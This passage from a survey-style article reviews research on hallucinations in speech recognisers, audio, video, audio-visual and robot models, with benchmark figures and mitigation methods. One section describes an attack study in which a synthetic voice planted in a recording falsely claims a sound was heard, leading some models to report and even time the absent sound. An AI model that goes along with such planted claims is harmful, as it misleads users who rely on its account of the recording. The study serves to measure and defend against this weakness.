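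In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 recordings without speech, and it produced words for 40.3% of them. "Thank you" made up a quarter of these invented transcripts and "thanks for watching" another tenth. Whisper also produced "subtitles by the amara org community", a credit line from a subtitling site. Barański and colleagues trace such phrases to the video transcripts in Whisper's training data.

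The sound had limited influence on which phrase Whisper wrote. When the researchers cut or repeated 200 recordings to fixed lengths, the same sound often led to different text at different lengths. Whisper wrote text for 52.1% of the recordings at one second, 11.6% at ten seconds and 62.3% at thirty.

The encoder seems to detect that speech is absent. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) found that simple classifiers could predict from the encoder's activity whether a recording was likely to cause an invention. Shifting that activity reduced large-v3's rate of invented speech on recordings without speech from 86.88% to 27.33%, but slightly increased errors on real speech. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) cut such inventions by over 80% by adjusting a few attention heads in the decoder. As with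 the five-legged animals, the model may fail to use information it already has.

### Newer systems on silence and noise

Zolkepli found higher rates for large-v3 than Barański and colleagues' 40.3%. The model wrote words for 26 of 42 clips of silence or faint room noise and for 89.9% of 1,168 clips of other sounds without a voice. The difference probably comes mostly from the settings, since Barański and colleagues kept more of Whisper's built-in safeguards. Many companies run Whisper on software that lacks those safeguards.

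More recent recognisers do better, but they still invent text. In *Whisper-Aware LLM*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 clips of machine hum, wind and other noise, some with speech too faint to make out. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each produced text for 25.2% of the clips with no transcribable speech, and Fun-ASR did so for 29.3%.

These newer systems pass the sound to a full language model trained on large amounts of text. One might expect this to strengthen the language prior and produce more invented speech. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* by replacing pieces totalling 30% of each recording with silence, in about 26,000 recordings of people reading English sentences. The table shows how many words some of the recognisers inserted.

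| Recogniser | Where its decoder learned language | Inserted words |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper-small | transcripts of speech | 51,797 |
| Whisper-large-v3 | transcripts of speech | 10,365 |
| Granite-Speech 8B | large amounts of text | 10,187 |
| Canary-Qwen 2.5B | large amounts of text | 4,552 |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | large amounts of text | 1,353 |

Most of Whisper-small's insertions were loops, where it repeated a phrase over and over. Wav2Vec2, a fifth type of system, has no language model. It inserted garbled sounds but hardly ever looped. So loops probably come from the decoder, but a decoder with more knowledge of text doesn't necessarily invent more. Ginjala and colleagues attribute the differences among the newer systems to how strongly each one compresses the sound before the language model receives it. Granite compresses it most and Qwen3-ASR least. The systems also had different training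 data, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

Accented speech, like silence, can lead Whisper to invent words. On Indian-accented English, Whisper-large-v3 inserted 9.62 words for every 100 spoken, compared with 1.53 for the smaller Whisper-medium. It transcribed "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys" as "perhaps we should just go and see what happens", a far more common phrase.

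Heavy noise can have the same effect on a general multimodal model. In one scene from *RSA-Bench* (2026), the word error rate of Qwen3-Omni rose from 1.72% with no added noise to 557% with four sources of noise. This rate counts replaced, missing and inserted words against the number of words spoken:

$$\text{word error rate} = \frac{\text{replaced} + \text{missing} + \text{inserted}}{\text{spoken}}$$

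Replaced and missing words together can't outnumber the words spoken, so they account for at most 100 percentage points of the word error rate. Qwen3-Omni must therefore have inserted an average of at least 4.57 words per spoken word.

### The cost of keeping quiet

The usual remedy is a voice activity detector, a small model that removes whatever it classifies as silence before the recogniser runs. When Barański and colleagues added noises before and after short spoken sentences, Whisper produced loops or known stock phrases for 21.3% of them. A detector called Silero reduced the rate to 0.2%.

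But a detector can also mistake quiet speech for silence. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026) tested dictation systems on whispered messages. Putting a Silero detector in front of Whisper raised Whisper's word error rate on whispered speech from 10.1% to 51.4%. Commercial services may have the same problem. Zoom's and OpenAI's dictation systems had almost equal error rates on ordinary speech in a quiet room, but Zoom's left out 28% of the whispered words and OpenAI's left out 1%. These messages came from one speaker. On recordings of 107 other people, Zoom's system and three others left out between 7% and 31% of the whispered words, while six systems left out under 2%.

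Training a model not to invent speech can also make it miss real speech. Zolkepli tested a Malay version of Whisper whose developers had added many clips without speech to its training data. It wrote words for only 9.3% of the clips of non-speech sounds, but it recovered only 41.1% of short spoken phrases, compared with 69.8% for Whisper large-v3. Zolkepli concludes that the model had learned to avoid writing rather than to recognise silence.

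To teach the difference, Zolkepli collected the phrases that Whisper tends to invent and had speech synthesisers read them aloud. The training data included recordings without a voice, where the right transcript was empty, and recordings in which a voice said "thank you for watching". Zolkepli trained 33 pairs of models with the same settings, using the spoken phrases to train only one model in each pair. In 31 pairs, adding the phrases reduced invented words on real recordings without a voice, and in 32 it improved the recovery of spoken phrases. The table shows the pair that contains Zolkepli's preferred model, in per cent.

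| Version of Whisper large-v3 | Voice-free clips with invented words | Spoken phrases recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.9 | 69.8 |
| Trained without the spoken phrases | 15.0 | 51.1 |
| Trained with the spoken phrases | 47.8 | 82.7 |

The version trained without the spoken phrases wrote words for fewer voice-free clips, but it also missed real speech. The preferred model improved on the original in both respects, and it wrote words for one of the 42 silent clips, compared with 26 for the original. The original's 99.9% isn't a typical rate, since Zolkepli had collected most of the voice-free clips because large-v3 wrote words for them. The gain in recovered phrases may also be overstated, because synthetic voices produced both the training and the test phrases. The training also made the model worse in other languages, raising its average character error rate across 58 languages from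 30.5% to 39.8%.

Xu and colleagues instead gave their recogniser a measure of how reliable the sound is. A small added network tries to predict the pitch of the voice at each moment, which is hard to do when there is no voice. The larger its error, the lower the confidence $h_t$ for that moment. The language model then adds this confidence to its attention score for the sound:

$$\text{score}_t = \frac{q \cdot k_t}{\sqrt{d}} + w\,h_t$$

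The first term is the ordinary attention score, computed from vectors $q$ and $k_t$ of length $d$, and $w$ is a learned weight. The language model also receives a summary of the whole recording's quality as an extra instruction. The complete system wrote text for 4.5% of the noise clips. It also made fewer errors on whispered speech than competing systems, so it didn't achieve that rate by ignoring quiet voices. However, its training included 200 hours of pure noise, which may account for part of the improvement.

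### Sounds that fit the scene and sounds that don't

Other audio models describe a recording or answer questions about it. If one reports a barking dog that isn't in the recording, the cause may be that such scenes often include a dog, or that the model hardly used the audio. *Audio Hallucination Attacks* (Seth, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a test to tell these causes apart.

The researchers took recordings of everyday sounds and music that people had described consistently. For each recording, Gemini 3 Pro proposed two absent sounds that would fit the scene, such as a cow in a recording made outdoors, and two that would not, such as electronic beeping in a nature recording. The researchers then asked the models about each absent sound in two ways. In the direct question, they asked whether the sound was there, as POPE does for objects in pictures. In the presupposing question, they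 assumed it was there and asked, for instance, how many times the cow moos. The table shows how often each model accepted the absent sound, in per cent.

| Model | Direct, unlikely sound | Direct, fitting sound | Presupposed, unlikely sound | Presupposed, fitting sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-AQA | 71.7 | 80.1 | 80.0 | 77.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 23.6 | 28.3 | 68.7 | 79.2 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 22.6 | 21.4 | 76.3 | 86.0 |
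| Audio Flamingo 3 | 1.9 | 15.6 | 87.1 | 89.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.9 | 22.0 | 59.7 | 71.1 |
| GPT 4 Audio | 24.4 | 64.3 | 84.4 | 90.7 |

None of the sounds in these questions was present. When asked about them directly, GPT 4 Audio was the most influenced by expectation and accepted fitting sounds 40 percentage points more often than unlikely ones. The gap was 14 points for Audio Flamingo 3 and 11 for Gemini 3 Pro, and Qwen3-Omni showed no such effect. R1-AQA said yes even to unlikely sounds 71.7% of the time. Because the correct answer was always "no", these questions can't show whether it failed to process the audio or just tends to answer "yes".

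Errors in the answer key could explain some of the gap between fitting and unlikely sounds, as with the absent objects in HalluScope. For example, a listener who wrote "wind in the trees" may have left out a distant dog.

For most of the models, though, the wording of the question had a larger effect than the choice of sound. Audio Flamingo 3 accepted an unlikely sound in 1.9% of cases when asked directly and in 87.1% when the question presupposed it, so it could evidently tell that nearly all of these sounds were absent. Gemini 3 Pro correctly denied that a recording of ocean waves contained seagulls, but described them when asked how far away they seemed to be.

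Seth and colleagues also put the false claim into the recording itself. A synthetic voice says something like "Wait, I definitely heard a dog barking in the distance", and then the original recording plays. When asked to describe everything audible, Gemini 3 Pro reported the plausible but absent sound in 38.8% of cases, GPT 4 Audio in 96.3%, and R1-AQA in only 10.5%. In one case, a voice wondered about a car horn before a piece of blues music. Gemini 3 Pro then described a piercing "horn" sound in the music and, when asked, placed the car horn between 8 and 12 seconds. Trusting another listener about a faint noise might be reasonable, but Gemini 3 Pro also gave a time that the voice had not mentioned.

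When told to think step by step, Qwen2.5-Omni accepted unlikely sounds less often on direct questions (13.6%, down from 23.6%) but more often on questions that presupposed the sound (82.9%, up from 68.7%). Preference training on 120,000 examples roughly halved the error rate on presupposing questions about fitting sounds, to 40.2%, but raised it on direct questions about them from 28.3% to 33.2%. The training set also included questions about real sounds to keep the model from denying everything, but the test covers only absent sounds, so it doesn't measure whether this worked.

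### A goat in running water

Seth and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Omni paid less attention to the recording when a question presupposed a sound. This suggests that too little attention to the audio causes invented sounds. Sun, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *From Attention to Semantics*, tested this explanation on open descriptions, where no question presupposed a sound. They had Audio Flamingo 3 describe 495 recordings and found that its total attention to the audio was about the same when it named invented sounds as when it named real ones.

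The real and invented sounds differed in what the model attended to. Sun and colleagues took the internal vectors for the most-attended moments and found the most similar vectors that the same language model produces when it reads descriptions of sounds. In one recording, the model had reported flowing water, which was real, and a bleating goat, which was not. The vectors for the water resembled those for text about water, but the vectors for the goat did not resemble those for text about goats. As a control, the researchers tested the method on recordings with known contents. The retrieved text matched the contents for 64% of the vectors, compared with 3% when silence replaced the recordings.

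They turned this into a detector by counting matches. For every sound $e$ in a description, each of the three most-attended moments $i$ in each of several layers $\ell$ gets one vote $v$, which is 1 if the retrieved text mentions a matching sound and 0 otherwise:

$$S(e) = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} v_{e,i}^{(\ell)}$$

A sound with too few votes counts as invented. For Audio Flamingo 3 on one dataset, 86% of the sounds the detector flagged were invented, and it caught 66% of all invented sounds. These figures probably overstate the detector's accuracy because, according to the paper's appendix, the test recordings were selected after the outcomes were known.

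To test the cause, Sun and colleagues silenced the moments the model had attended to most while writing about the goat, then had it describe the altered recording. The new description no longer mentioned the goat, but it also left out the water. They then tried a more careful version that protects the moments linked to well-supported sounds and silences only the others, and ran it on many recordings. The table gives the results as percentages for 500 recordings per model.

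| Model | Invented share of reported sounds, before | After | Real sounds reported, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 22.7 | 14.9 | 31.8 | 34.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 30.5 | 21.4 | 35.5 | 38.6 |
| Step-Audio 2 mini | 19.7 | 19.4 | 30.5 | 27.8 |

In the first two models, the invented share fell by about a third and the descriptions covered slightly more of the real sounds, so the models weren't just saying less. Some of the inventions were probably mishearings, in which a real but unclear sound led the model to name the wrong thing, because silencing parts of the recording should have made little difference if they had all come from text alone. Step-Audio 2 mini hardly improved, and on a second dataset Qwen2.5-Omni invented less but also reported fewer real sounds.

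Mishearing also seems to be common in other models. *Noise-Aware In-Context Learning for Hallucination Mitigation in ALLMs* (Huang, Zaman and Unoki, 2026) sorts the errors in descriptions of 1,000 recordings into four types: a wrong detail about a real sound, a wrong source for a real sound, a guess from common sense, and an event with no basis in the recording. A wrong source was the most common type, or tied for it, in all 13 models compared, and affected 14% to 31% of the recordings. Events with no basis affected 7% to 22%. Another language model sorted the errors and could only infer whether common sense had caused them, so the results for the third type are less reliable than the rest.

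To reduce these errors, the researchers gave Qwen2.5-Omni three short clips of artificial noise with no identifiable event before each recording, paired with cautious descriptions such as "continuous background noise". The share of its descriptions that contained an error fell from 26.5% to 17.0%, whereas examples of real recordings with ordinary captions gave no improvement. Part of the improvement came from vaguer descriptions, which used fewer verbs that name a specific event.

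## Video, and sight and sound together

Video allows two kinds of error that a single picture or audio recording does not. A model can invent the order or outcome of events. If the video has a soundtrack, the model can also report a sound that isn't there because of something it saw, or an object that isn't there because of something it heard.

Most models receive a video as a few frames, which the image encoder processes as still pictures. When a few dozen frames cover several minutes, a brief action can fall between two of them, and the model has to infer what happened. *CounterVid* (2026) describes two tests of the resulting errors. EventHallusion has about 700 questions on events that models may report because of language priors, and VidHalluc covers wrong actions, wrong order and misread scene changes in about 5,000 videos. Errors in order and their causes are hard to isolate in ordinary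 videos because most things happen in the usual sequence.

### Ashes before the fire

Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *What Happens When*, showed GPT-4o a video of someone making a campfire and asked it to put three events in order: arranging stones around pine needles, lighting the needles, and looking at the burnt ashes. GPT-4o got the order right. The researchers then swapped the first and last parts of the video, so that the ashes came first, and GPT-4o gave the same answer.

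They repeated the experiment with two collections of instructional videos, each video containing three to six events. To measure how far the models relied on the usual sequence, they took the videos that a model had ordered correctly in the original version and wrongly in the shuffled one, and computed

$$\eta = \frac{\text{videos with the same answer both times}}{\text{all videos right in the original and wrong when shuffled}}$$

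The table shows the results for one collection, in per cent.

| Model | Correct, original | Correct, shuffled | $\eta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.6 | 1.8 | 85.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 32.6 | 2.6 | 93.2 |
| GPT-4o | 40.8 | 2.1 | 80.0 |

On the other collection, $\eta$ ranged from 78% to 91%. A random guess puts three events in the right order one time in six and puts six events in the right order one time in 720, so 2% may be no better than chance.

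These models, which now have much newer successors, could follow the order of events when the events didn't form a familiar story. Ahn and colleagues tested this with VECTOR, which joins unrelated clips, such as swimming followed by eating spaghetti. With four clips, GPT-4o listed the events in the right order 80% of the time, compared with 85% for people. With eight clips, GPT-4o fell to 52% and people to 80%. The comparison with the instructional videos is imperfect because the researchers built VECTOR from actions that models recognise well.

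The open model LLaVA-OneVision got only 23% of the four-clip videos right. Yet it still did well on older video tests when the researchers shuffled the frames, so those tests hardly required it to know the order of events. Asadi and colleagues found that models can answer many questions in such tests with no video at all.

### When the frames don't settle the order

A model can also invent an order when neither sequence is more usual than the other. *EvOrderBench* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the first frames show a lamp off and a notebook closed, and the last frames show the lamp on and the notebook open. These frames don't show which change came first, but Qwen3-VL-32B answered that the lamp was turned on first. Two more frames from the middle of the recording show that the notebook was opened first.

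The test uses 579 real episodes of people handling objects. For nearly every episode, the model receives sets of four and six frames that establish the order of two actions, and sets of the same sizes that don't, so it can't use the number of frames to tell whether the order is clear. The prompt includes a warning that neither action is guaranteed to have happened and an instruction to answer "unclear" unless the images establish the order. Each question appears twice, with the positions of the two actions swapped.

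Feng and colleagues don't report how accurately people answer, but in a check of 128 inputs, two annotators working independently agreed on every label for 125 (97.7%), which gives a rough idea. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. In the last column, an episode counts as correct only if the model got all eight questions right.

| Model | Order settled | Order not settled | All eight right |
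|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B | 81.3 | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| MiniCPM-V4.7 | 93.9 | 21.6 | 19.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 88.6 | 32.9 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking | 93.3 | 68.4 | 48.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B with reasoning | 95.0 | 83.3 | 67.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 96.8 | 91.3 | 83.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 97.7 | 96.9 | 90.5 |

MiniCPM-V4.7 would look almost as good as the commercial models on a test without the "unclear" option. GPT-6.1 Sol invented an order of events in only about 3% of the cases where the evidence didn't settle one. The rate is probably higher in ordinary use, because people who ask what happened first in a video don't usually include a paragraph about insufficient evidence, as the test prompt did.

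The wording of the questions can't explain the invented orders. When the open models had to choose without images, they picked the true order about half the time. But when they stated an order from insufficient frames and stuck to it after the actions swapped positions, they were right 58% to 84% of the time, depending on the model. They seem to have guessed from visual clues, whereas GPT-4o followed the familiar sequence with the campfire.

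Seeing only one of the two actions was often enough for a model to say which came first. Qwen3-VL-32B correctly answered "unclear" 74.4% of the time when the frames showed neither action, but only 6.5% of the time when they showed one. In one case its reasoning version, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, wrote that no frame showed one of the actions and then concluded that the other had come first, although the missing frames show that it came second.

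Reasoning still helped overall. Switching it on in Qwen3.8-27B raised accuracy from 69.5% to 83.3% on the unsettled cases and from 77.0% to 95.0% on the settled ones, so the model didn't just become more cautious. Many of the remaining errors came from recordings that begin after the first action. For example, Qwen3.8-27B reasoned that a green object already visible in the first frame must have arrived before a red one that wasn't. This is a sensible guess, and it counts as an error only because the question asks what happened during the recording and the green object may have been there from the start.

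Another check is to play the frames backwards. Feng and colleagues describe an earlier test, *Caved or Convinced*, that compares forward and reversed frames to decide when a model should abstain. A model that states the same order both ways can't have read that order from the frames.

### The splash of a fish

*MAD*, a paper from the Korean institute KAIST (Chung, Kim and colleagues, 2026), gives an example in which a recording shows a man standing in front of a boat. A model reports "the occasional splash of a fish jumping out of the water", although the recording contains no splash. Antipov (2026) covered the example on the Russian news site SecurityLab in August 2026.

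The audio models in the previous section also reported sounds that fitted the scene, but they could only infer the scene from other sounds or the user's words. A model that takes only sound can't detect that a silent boat is in view. This error needs one channel that creates the expectation and another in which the expected thing is missing, so it can't occur in a model with one sense. It also runs from sound to sight, as when barking leads a model to report seeing a dog that the camera never showed.

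*AVHBench* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2024) tests both directions with 2,136 videos. One set of questions asks whether an object is making a sound, and half of these concern objects that are visible but silent. The other set asks whether something is visible, and half of these concern things that are audible but out of view. Such cases are uncommon in ordinary videos, so the researchers replaced the soundtracks of 1,030 videos with soundtracks from other videos.

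The six models they tested did badly. PandaGPT scored highest on both sets, with 58.5% on what was visible and 61.3% on what was audible, where guessing gives 50%. Video-LLaMA answered "yes" to almost every question. The developers of both models had trained them without sound, so these results are weak evidence about models trained with it. After the researchers trained Video-LLaMA on sound and on 87,624 questions made in a similar way, it scored 83.9% and 77.3%. It still did slightly better when it received only the video for questions about what was visible (85.2%) and only the audio for questions about what was audible (81.1%).

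In *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?*, Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence that the picture causes the invented sounds. They took 500 videos, replaced the soundtrack in half of them, and had another language model score Qwen2.5-Omni 3B's descriptions of the sounds against human captions. The descriptions scored 60% on the original videos and 23% on the altered ones. One altered video showed a helicopter over a city, but its soundtrack was a crying baby and a talking child. Qwen mentioned the child but also described the sound of the helicopter as "clear and distinct".

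The researchers then blocked the model's attention to the picture in its last layers while it wrote. Its score for sounds on the altered videos improved by roughly half. The soundtrack had not changed, so the picture must have been interfering. The model also held information about the real sounds internally, much of which its written descriptions left out. When the researchers translated its internal vectors for the soundtrack into words, those words scored 61.4%.

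Selvakumar and colleagues suspect that the habit comes from training on mostly visual data. They gave Qwen2.5-Omni's answers, word by word, to Qwen2.5-VL, a related model that takes pictures but no sound. Of the tokens that described sounds, 66% matched Qwen2.5-VL's top prediction for the next token, and another 19% matched its second or third. These figures probably overstate how much came from the picture, since any model can guess from the words alone how a sentence about the sound of a helicopter continues.

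### Asking the model which sense it needs

MAD, the remedy in the KAIST paper, needs no training. It first asks the model whether the question requires sound, video or both, and turns the probabilities of the three answers into weights $w_s$, $w_v$ and $w_b$ that add up to 1. It then computes the score of each possible next token four times, with both senses, with each one alone and with neither. As *CAD* (2026) points out, the method amounts to a weighted sum of these four scores. Collecting the terms gives

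$$2(1+\gamma w_b)\,z_{\text{both}} + (1+\gamma(w_s - w_b))\,z_{\text{sound}} + (1+\gamma(w_v - w_b))\,z_{\text{video}} - \gamma(w_s+w_v)\,z_{\text{neither}}$$

where $z$ is a score and the constant $\gamma$ is 2.5. For a question purely about sound, the four multipliers are 2, 3.5, 1 and −2.5. The boat therefore has less influence on the answer, but it still has some.

With MAD, Qwen2.5-Omni 7B's accuracy on AVHBench rose from 73.0% to 78.7% on questions about sounds and from 80.7% to 84.4% on questions about visible things. Chung and colleagues don't report the share of "yes" answers, so part of the gain could come from a general shift towards "no". On CMM, a similar test, MAD raised VideoLLaMA2-AV's accuracy from 73.5% to 81.3%, but fixed, equal weights gave 79.4%. About three quarters of that improvement therefore came from combining the four runs, without adjusting the weights to the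 question.

MAD is also slow. With Qwen2.5-Omni, it averaged 16.6 seconds per answer in *Mitigating Cross-Modal Hallucinations by Correcting Modality Misrouting in Omnimodal LLMs* (2026), compared with 4.8 seconds for an older contrastive method.

### Does text still dominate?

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *OmniDPO* that text dominates even in models that also take pictures and sound, so that learned expectations about words outweigh the visual and audio input. They cite earlier studies and one example of their own, in which Qwen2.5-Omni answers that people are talking in a recording that contains a bus engine and a car horn. But they attribute the invented speech to visual cues, so the example is at least as good evidence that pictures dominate.

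In *Beyond Text-Dominance*, Yan, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a sentence, a picture and a sound, each about a different subject, and asked what the example was mainly about. Eight models chose the subject of the picture more than half the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose it in 72% of cases and the subject of the sentence in 7%. The other two, Qwen3-Omni and Ming-Lite-Omni 1.5, chose the subject of the sentence in 52% of cases. No model chose the subject of the sound in more than 21%.

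The two papers don't directly contradict each other, because a sentence in the input is different from an expectation learned from text. Still, "text dominates" is too simple a description of these models, whose most consistent weakness is making too little use of sound.

The training that Chen and colleagues propose addresses both problems. It is a form of preference training on 9,141 pairs based on 1,076 videos. In some pairs, the preferred answer takes the soundtrack into account and the rejected one ignores it. In others, the answer stays the same and the input changes, so that the model learns to give the right answer $y^+$ a higher probability with the clear video $v$ than with a noisy copy $v^-$:

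$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{video}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p(y^+\mid v, a)}{p_0(y^+\mid v, a)} - \log\frac{p(y^+\mid v^-, a)}{p_0(y^+\mid v^-, a)}\right]\right)$$

Here $a$ is the soundtrack, $p_0$ is the original model, and $\beta$ is a constant. Every probability also depends on the question. A corresponding loss compares clear and noisy sound. Both losses reward the model for depending on its input, which is roughly what $\Delta$ measures in the first section.

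The paper gives accuracy, recall and the share of "yes" answers on AVHBench, from which one can work out how often the models said "yes" to things that were and were not there (in per cent):

| Model | Visible things affirmed | Unseen things affirmed | Real sounds affirmed | Absent sounds affirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni, before | 88.6 | 40.3 | 98.8 | 63.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, after | 78.7 | 9.9 | 94.9 | 39.9 |
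| MiniCPM-o 2.6, before | 78.8 | 28.8 | 78.6 | 32.5 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6, after | 81.2 | 27.5 | 80.7 | 27.3 |

Qwen2.5-Omni stopped reporting most of the unseen things, but it also missed nearly twice as many visible ones as before, so some of its improvement came from reporting fewer things overall. MiniCPM-o 2.6 improved much less, but it improved in all four columns, which reporting fewer things can't explain.

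Preference training on the answers alone gave Qwen2.5-Omni little or no benefit, so the noisy inputs were important. Training with noisy video but not noisy sound raised its accuracy about visible things from 74.1% to 82.4%, but the benefit did not carry over to sounds, where accuracy fell slightly from 67.6% to 66.3%.

### When sight and sound agree

A second sense should help when the two agree, as when seeing a dog makes a faint bark easier to identify. Few studies have measured this, and they found small benefits. AVHBench allows a rough estimate because its questions whose correct answer is "yes" concern things that are both visible and audible. The next table shows how often PandaGPT answered "yes" with one sense and with both, calculated in the same way from the scores Kim and colleagues report.

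| Question about | Only the relevant sense | Both senses |
|---|---|---|
| Something visible and audible: is it visible? | 89.2 | 91.1 |
| Something only audible: is it visible? | 59.2 | 73.5 |
| Something visible and audible: does it make a sound? | 81.6 | 86.6 |
| Something only visible: does it make a sound? | 53.4 | 64.4 |

Adding the second input, whether video or audio, reduced PandaGPT's misses by 2 points for objects and 5 for sounds when the two inputs matched. But it increased false reports by 14 points for objects and 11 for sounds when they conflicted. PandaGPT answered "yes" more often with both inputs in every comparison, so even the small reduction in misses may not reflect better perception.

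Selvakumar and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in the newer Qwen2.5-Omni. On videos with their original soundtrack, blocking attention to the picture made descriptions of the sounds about 10% worse, while blocking attention to the sound made no difference to descriptions of what was visible. The picture may help through the same tendency that leads models to report sounds that aren't there, since a model that reports barking whenever it sees a dog will be right whenever the dog barks.

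Film scenes are a more natural test, since their makers choose picture and sound to go together. In *Senses Wide Shut*, Nguyen, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked eight open models questions about 500 unaltered film clips. Some questions contained one false detail, such as a blue shirt where the clip shows a maroon one. Three of the models rejected 5 to 6 percentage points more of the false visual details when the soundtrack was removed. Only MiniCPM-o 2.6 did better on both kinds of detail with picture and sound together, but it still rejected only 9.0% of the false visual details (4.4 points more than with the picture alone) and 6.6% of the false sounds (5.8 points more than with the soundtrack alone).

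## Robots and simulated agents

When a model controls a robot, it outputs a plan or a movement. A plan can include a dishwasher that the kitchen doesn't have. A movement can't be false the way a statement can, but it can be ungrounded. For example, an arm may close on an empty patch of table because a bottle always stood there in training, even if the camera now shows no bottle. A model can also report that a failed step succeeded. Unlike models that describe photographs, robots get new images at every step, which could expose the mistake.

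### Plans for missing objects

*HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 language models on household orders that didn't match the scene. Each scene was a text list of objects and their states from one of two simulators, VirtualHome or BEHAVIOR. The models had to turn each order into formal goals, which other software would then turn into movements. The 2,574 prompts contain four kinds of mismatch: the order mentions an extra object that isn't in the scene, the scene lacks objects the task needs, the scene lists objects under another name, or the scene comes from an unrelated room that contains nothing the task needs.

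One order was "Place book on the shelf", and the list contained a scanner, a table and a floor. Neither the book nor the shelf was on the list, so a sound planner would have returned no goals or reported what was missing. One model instead returned the goal that the book should be on top of the shelf. A robot that followed this goal would search for a book, try to pick it up and then look for a shelf. Chakraborty and colleagues didn't simulate any movements, so we don't know what would have happened next.

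They adapted POPE to score the plans by the share of absent objects that a model's goals mention. In the example, this share is 100% because both objects are absent and the goal mentions both. The table shows the results for VirtualHome as percentages.

| Model | Some needed objects missing | All needed objects missing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 36.6 | 66.5 |
| GPT-4o | 31.1 | 60.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45.5 | 40.1 |
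| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 50.9 | 61.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning | 39.0 | 47.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3 | 20.1 |

These models are old now. On BEHAVIOR, where the orders spell out simpler actions, no model exceeded 29% in either condition. Reasoning made Gemini 2.5 Flash worse on VirtualHome, and the written reasoning of two smaller models suggests how that can happen. One wrote that the washing machine wasn't on the list but that the task implied it, and then included it.

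A plan can also be wrong without mentioning anything absent. When a model had to turn on a missing washing machine, it turned on the shower instead. Among Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers that mentioned no absent object, 66% correctly contained no plan when everything was missing, but only 6% did when some objects were missing. (HEAL counts any plan as wrong in both cases, although a partial plan might sometimes be useful.)

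A small experiment in HEAL tests whether an image of the scene helps. Three vision-language models received instructions that mentioned an extra object that wasn't in the scene, along with an image of the scene, a text list of its objects, or both. Gemma 3 12B included the absent object 36.7% of the time with the image, 33.0% with the list and 24.1% with both. The other two models showed the same pattern. Adding the image to the list reduced the error, but the image alone was slightly worse than the list alone, probably because a model given the list doesn't have to recognise the objects itself.

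*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models abstain when given orders that a robot should not carry out as given. It used 1,250 real images from robotics datasets and 6,069 such orders. Some name a missing object, some are ambiguous ("Move the wooden block" when there are several) and some are impossible. Asking for clarification counted as abstention. Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained most often, in 39.0% of cases. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, a Google model designed for planning robot actions, abstained in 16.5%. Averaged over six models, the abstention rate was 41.3% for orders naming a missing object and 2.6% for ambiguous orders.

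Much of this seems to depend on whether the model is told it may refuse. When Yeke and colleagues added an abstention policy to the prompt, Gemini Robotics ER's abstention rate rose from 18.2% to 90.8% on a subset of 1,000 orders. But every order in the test called for abstention, so the result doesn't show whether the model could still tell good orders from bad ones. No robot moved in this study either.

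### Reaching for the usual place

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. It usually starts as a vision-language model, which engineers then train to imitate recorded demonstrations. The trained network, called a policy, produces a short burst of movement, receives new images and computes the next burst.

Researchers often test policies on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, except for tiny shifts in the objects' positions. A policy can therefore score over 90% by repeating memorised movements.

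The researchers altered the scenes to see whether policies did this. When they removed the salad dressing, the arm still grasped where the bottle usually stood. When they put a can of soup there, the arm picked up the soup. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", the arm still went for the salad dressing. These are single examples, but they also measured success rates as they moved the object further from its usual position. For two policies, OpenVLA and $\pi_0$, success fell to zero beyond 0.2 of the simulator's units. The newer $\pi_{0.5}$ still had some success up to about 0.4.

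In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed seven aspects of the tasks one at a time. The table shows the percentage success rates of four policies on the original tasks and under four of these changes.

| Policy | Original | Reworded instruction | Objects moved or added | Camera changed | Arm starts elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 26.8 | 31.6 | 1.1 | 4.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 81.5 | 77.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 |
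| $\pi_0$ | 94.2 | 61.0 | 70.4 | 15.8 | 6.6 |
| $\pi_0$-FAST | 85.5 | 63.3 | 70.3 | 66.4 | 24.8 |

The fourth column, split in two, is better evidence of habit than the largest drops. Adding distracting objects hardly affected several policies, but moving the target sharply lowered their success, which suggests that they had learned where the target stands more than what it looks like. The largest drops may have another cause, since a policy that has only seen the table from one angle may misjudge distances from another. Success also fell to nearly zero when Fei and colleagues blacked out all the cameras, so the policies did depend on the images.

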